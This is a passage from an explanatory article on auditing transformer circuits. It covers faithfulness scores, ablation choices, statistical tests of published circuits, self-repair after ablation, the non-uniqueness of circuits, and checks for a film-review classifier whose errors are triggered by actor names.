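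Their results for individual sentences are more worrying, with some scores reaching tens of thousands of percent and many others far from 100. An average near 100 percent can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some inputs and fails on others. Feature circuits can also overshoot or fail. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. An auditor should plot the scores of individual reviews before trusting their average.

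Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of the same length. The circuit needs this edge if the test replaces its value with zero, which destroys that information, but not if the test uses the value from a counterfactual input, which preserves it.

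In their tests of automatic search, Conmy and colleagues looked for circuits using counterfactual activations but scored them against the circuit required under zero ablation. This mismatch explains some of the poor scores. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for searching and scoring, all three search methods recovered the correct circuits in two compiled models.

For the film-review classifier, zero ablation would require the circuit to include the components that restrict the answer to "A" or "B". Replacing only the actor's name doesn't change what those components compute, so the circuit can omit them. Both circuits are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable.

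Tests also differ in how strictly they treat edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of this using the edges shared by all their circuits for a model. Accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model, when they kept only those edges, and 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points. Only the stricter test is relevant to a claim that a particular head reads the actor's name from a particular MLP block.

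### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score needs a reference point. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides several reference points and applies them to four circuits from real transformers and two from compiled ones.

Their equivalence test compares the circuit and the full model input by input. If s is the score on the task, the hypothesis is

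|P(s(circuit) > s(model)) − 1/2| < ε,

with ε = 0.1 in the experiments. A circuit equivalent to the model should outscore it about half the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score still varies with the full model's. If it does, some of the information needed for the task was outside the circuit.

To test whether a circuit is minimal, Shi and colleagues measure how much removing each edge changes the circuit's score. As a baseline, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the effect, repeating this at least 1,000 times. They treat an edge as unnecessary if removing it has no clearly larger effect than removing most of the randomly added edges.

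| Test | Repeated sequences | Two names | Later year | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the circuit outscores the model | 3% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| Equivalence | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independence | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimality | Passes | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Removal does more harm than removing random edges outside the circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

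The entry for Python documentation is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text says the circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix says fewer than half of its edges have effects clearly different from those of random additions.

The compiled circuits met all the ideal criteria, which suggests that the tests are sensible. The circuits from trained models were well short of ideal but much better than chance. The two-name and later-year circuits, both in GPT-2 small, were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the two-name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

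For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with counterfactual ones did more harm than replacing the entire network's. This didn't happen when the replacement activations were zeros. The difference is probably because replacing everything produces an ordinary run on the counterfactual sentence, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two sentences, which never happens in an ordinary run. The remaining heads may then push the margin past its counterfactual value. A necessity score can therefore exceed 1 without the circuit being especially good.

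A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a difference, so it can pass because there were too few inputs to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. A pass on 30 suspicious reviews is weak evidence, and an auditor should also report the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

### Self-repair

Ablation can understate a component's role because later components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it completed factual statements. In their examples, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Several late MLP blocks that normally suppress the most likely answer also suppressed it less.

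As a result, two common measures of importance disagreed in most layers. McGrath and colleagues often found that ablating a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer directly contributed, even though ablation also deprives later layers of that layer's output. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this.

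Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution).

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers ablated heads in several families of models, using a million tokens for many of the models, and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers had substantial self-repair, but it was rarely complete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

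Some of this happens even if no other head or MLP block changes its output. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation before the output layer divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it scales up the rest by 2 percent. The remaining 9.5 grows to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the rescaling hides more than a third of the head's contribution. If the head instead contributed 0.5 to a margin of 1, the margin would fall by 0.49, and the rescaling would hide almost none of the contribution.

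Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation contributes around 30 percent, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. Much of the remaining self-repair comes from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to the margin and a neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.3. These neurons differ from one prompt to another, so an auditor can't identify them once and then ignore them.

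Backup heads can also hide almost all of the effect of removing a head. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads take over when the heads that copy the correct name are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the first one signalling to later ones that the job is done. This idea is supported by the fact that backup heads copy names in other kinds of text. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups, so it can't be a general rule.

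To find out what a head contributes, it is best to prevent repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the head's removal. Path patching does this, and the auditor can also hold the normalisation scale constant. Replacing the head's output with counterfactual or average activations is safer than replacing it with zeros, which changes the length of the final vector most. Comparing each head's direct effect with its total effect then shows where repair occurs. If the direct effect is much larger, the auditor should ablate the head together with the later heads that respond to its removal.

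An auditor who plans to disable heads in a deployed classifier should test with the other heads free to compensate, because they will compensate in deployment too. In the film-review classifier, for example, disabling a head that accounts for most of the name's effect in path patching may achieve almost nothing if another head takes over.

Self-repair is less harmful to circuit discovery than these examples may suggest. A search only has to identify which components matter, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. Their measured effects are still large even if self-repair hides half of each one. Errors are more likely among borderline components and on narrow tasks, where repair may be nearly complete.

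### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux and co-authors showed this in 2025 by exhaustively searching small networks trained on Boolean functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the search found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

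If this also holds for classifiers, "the circuit for the actor's name" may be one of thousands of equally good answers. Finding different circuits in two versions of a classifier then wouldn't show that the versions work differently.

A June 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues supports a less pessimistic reading. They repeated their circuit search three times on fresh data of the same kind. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's data as on its own. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

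They also tested whether edges found only in circuits for one kind of token, such as rare tokens, were specific to that kind. Adding these edges to the shared core raised accuracy on other tokens 81 to 97 percent as much as on the tokens used to select them. The edges had no effect on their own. With counterfactual activations, they still helped the original tokens slightly more, but this difference was not significant with averages and disappeared with zeros. The result with zeros is weak evidence because zeros reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy.

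The most direct test was to swap internal activations between runs on common and rare tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 percent of the time. We would expect this if both kinds of token use the same mechanism and the search merely selects among interchangeable connections.

A method that never finds differences would give the same result, so the researchers checked theirs on small transformers trained to follow two rules depending on a cue. They first confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their tests then correctly detected different circuits with different functions. The main finding therefore isn't just a failure of the tests, but they didn't examine differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

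This answers only part of Méloux and co-authors' objection. It suggests that several subgraphs can be samples of one mechanism, but doesn't show that the mechanism has only one correct description. Two people could agree on every edge and still disagree about whether a head detects this actor, actors in general, or any capitalised name. To choose between those descriptions, they would need to test the head on new inputs where the predictions differ.

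### When a difference between circuits is real

Sometimes circuits differ because the model really does treat inputs differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids selecting a circuit at all. Each edge e gets a score,

c(e) = average of (performance measure without e − performance measure with e),

and Sun compares two groups of inputs by the rank correlation of their scores. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between groups exceeds a chosen threshold.

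Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 groups of problems defined by the number of digits in each operand. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the groups formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect a sum. Swapping the lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

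The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one family, which suggests all the groups rely on some common components. The link with accuracy is also only a correlation. The scores measure changes in performance, so groups on which the model performs badly might produce unusual rankings for that reason alone.

Sun's results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Circuits that differ in structure may also differ in behaviour, and running each circuit on the other group's inputs, as suggested earlier for the film reviews, shows whether they do.

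### Checks for a classifier circuit

The first check is to test the circuit on reviews that were not used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 examples for each search, 225 to choose the threshold and 225 for the final test. Keeping all reviews of a film in the same split is also important, because the held-out reviews may otherwise repeat the plot, cast and phrasing of those used in the search. Repeating the search on several samples and keeping only the edges found in most searches will remove some of the edges that were included by chance.

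The test should then use a second kind of counterfactual. If the search replaced the planted name with neutral names, the test could replace it with a phrase of the same length, such as "the lead actor", or use average activations from reviews with many different names. The exact score will probably change, for the reasons Miller and colleagues identified, but the circuit should still carry most of the name's effect, including on most individual reviews.

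Each of these tests needs a random control, and preferably at least 100, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. If the circuit recovers 70 percent of the effect and the best control recovers 10 percent, the result is convincing, but if several controls recover 60 percent, the circuit's particular components matter much less than its size.

The most demanding check is to predict errors that nobody has seen yet. Eshuijs and colleagues already knew which name would cause mistakes, so they did not test their circuit this way. An auditor could insert each of several hundred other actors' names into the same set of correctly classified reviews. For each name, the auditor would measure how far the circuit alone moves the margin, with everything outside the circuit held at its values for a neutral name. The auditor would then write down which names should cause the most mistakes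 before running the full classifier.

These predictions need a baseline, such as a ranking of the names by how often they appeared in negative training reviews. If the circuit only matches that ranking, it adds nothing to a word count, but if it also identifies harmful names that were rare or absent in training, it reveals faults that the auditor could not have found by counting words.
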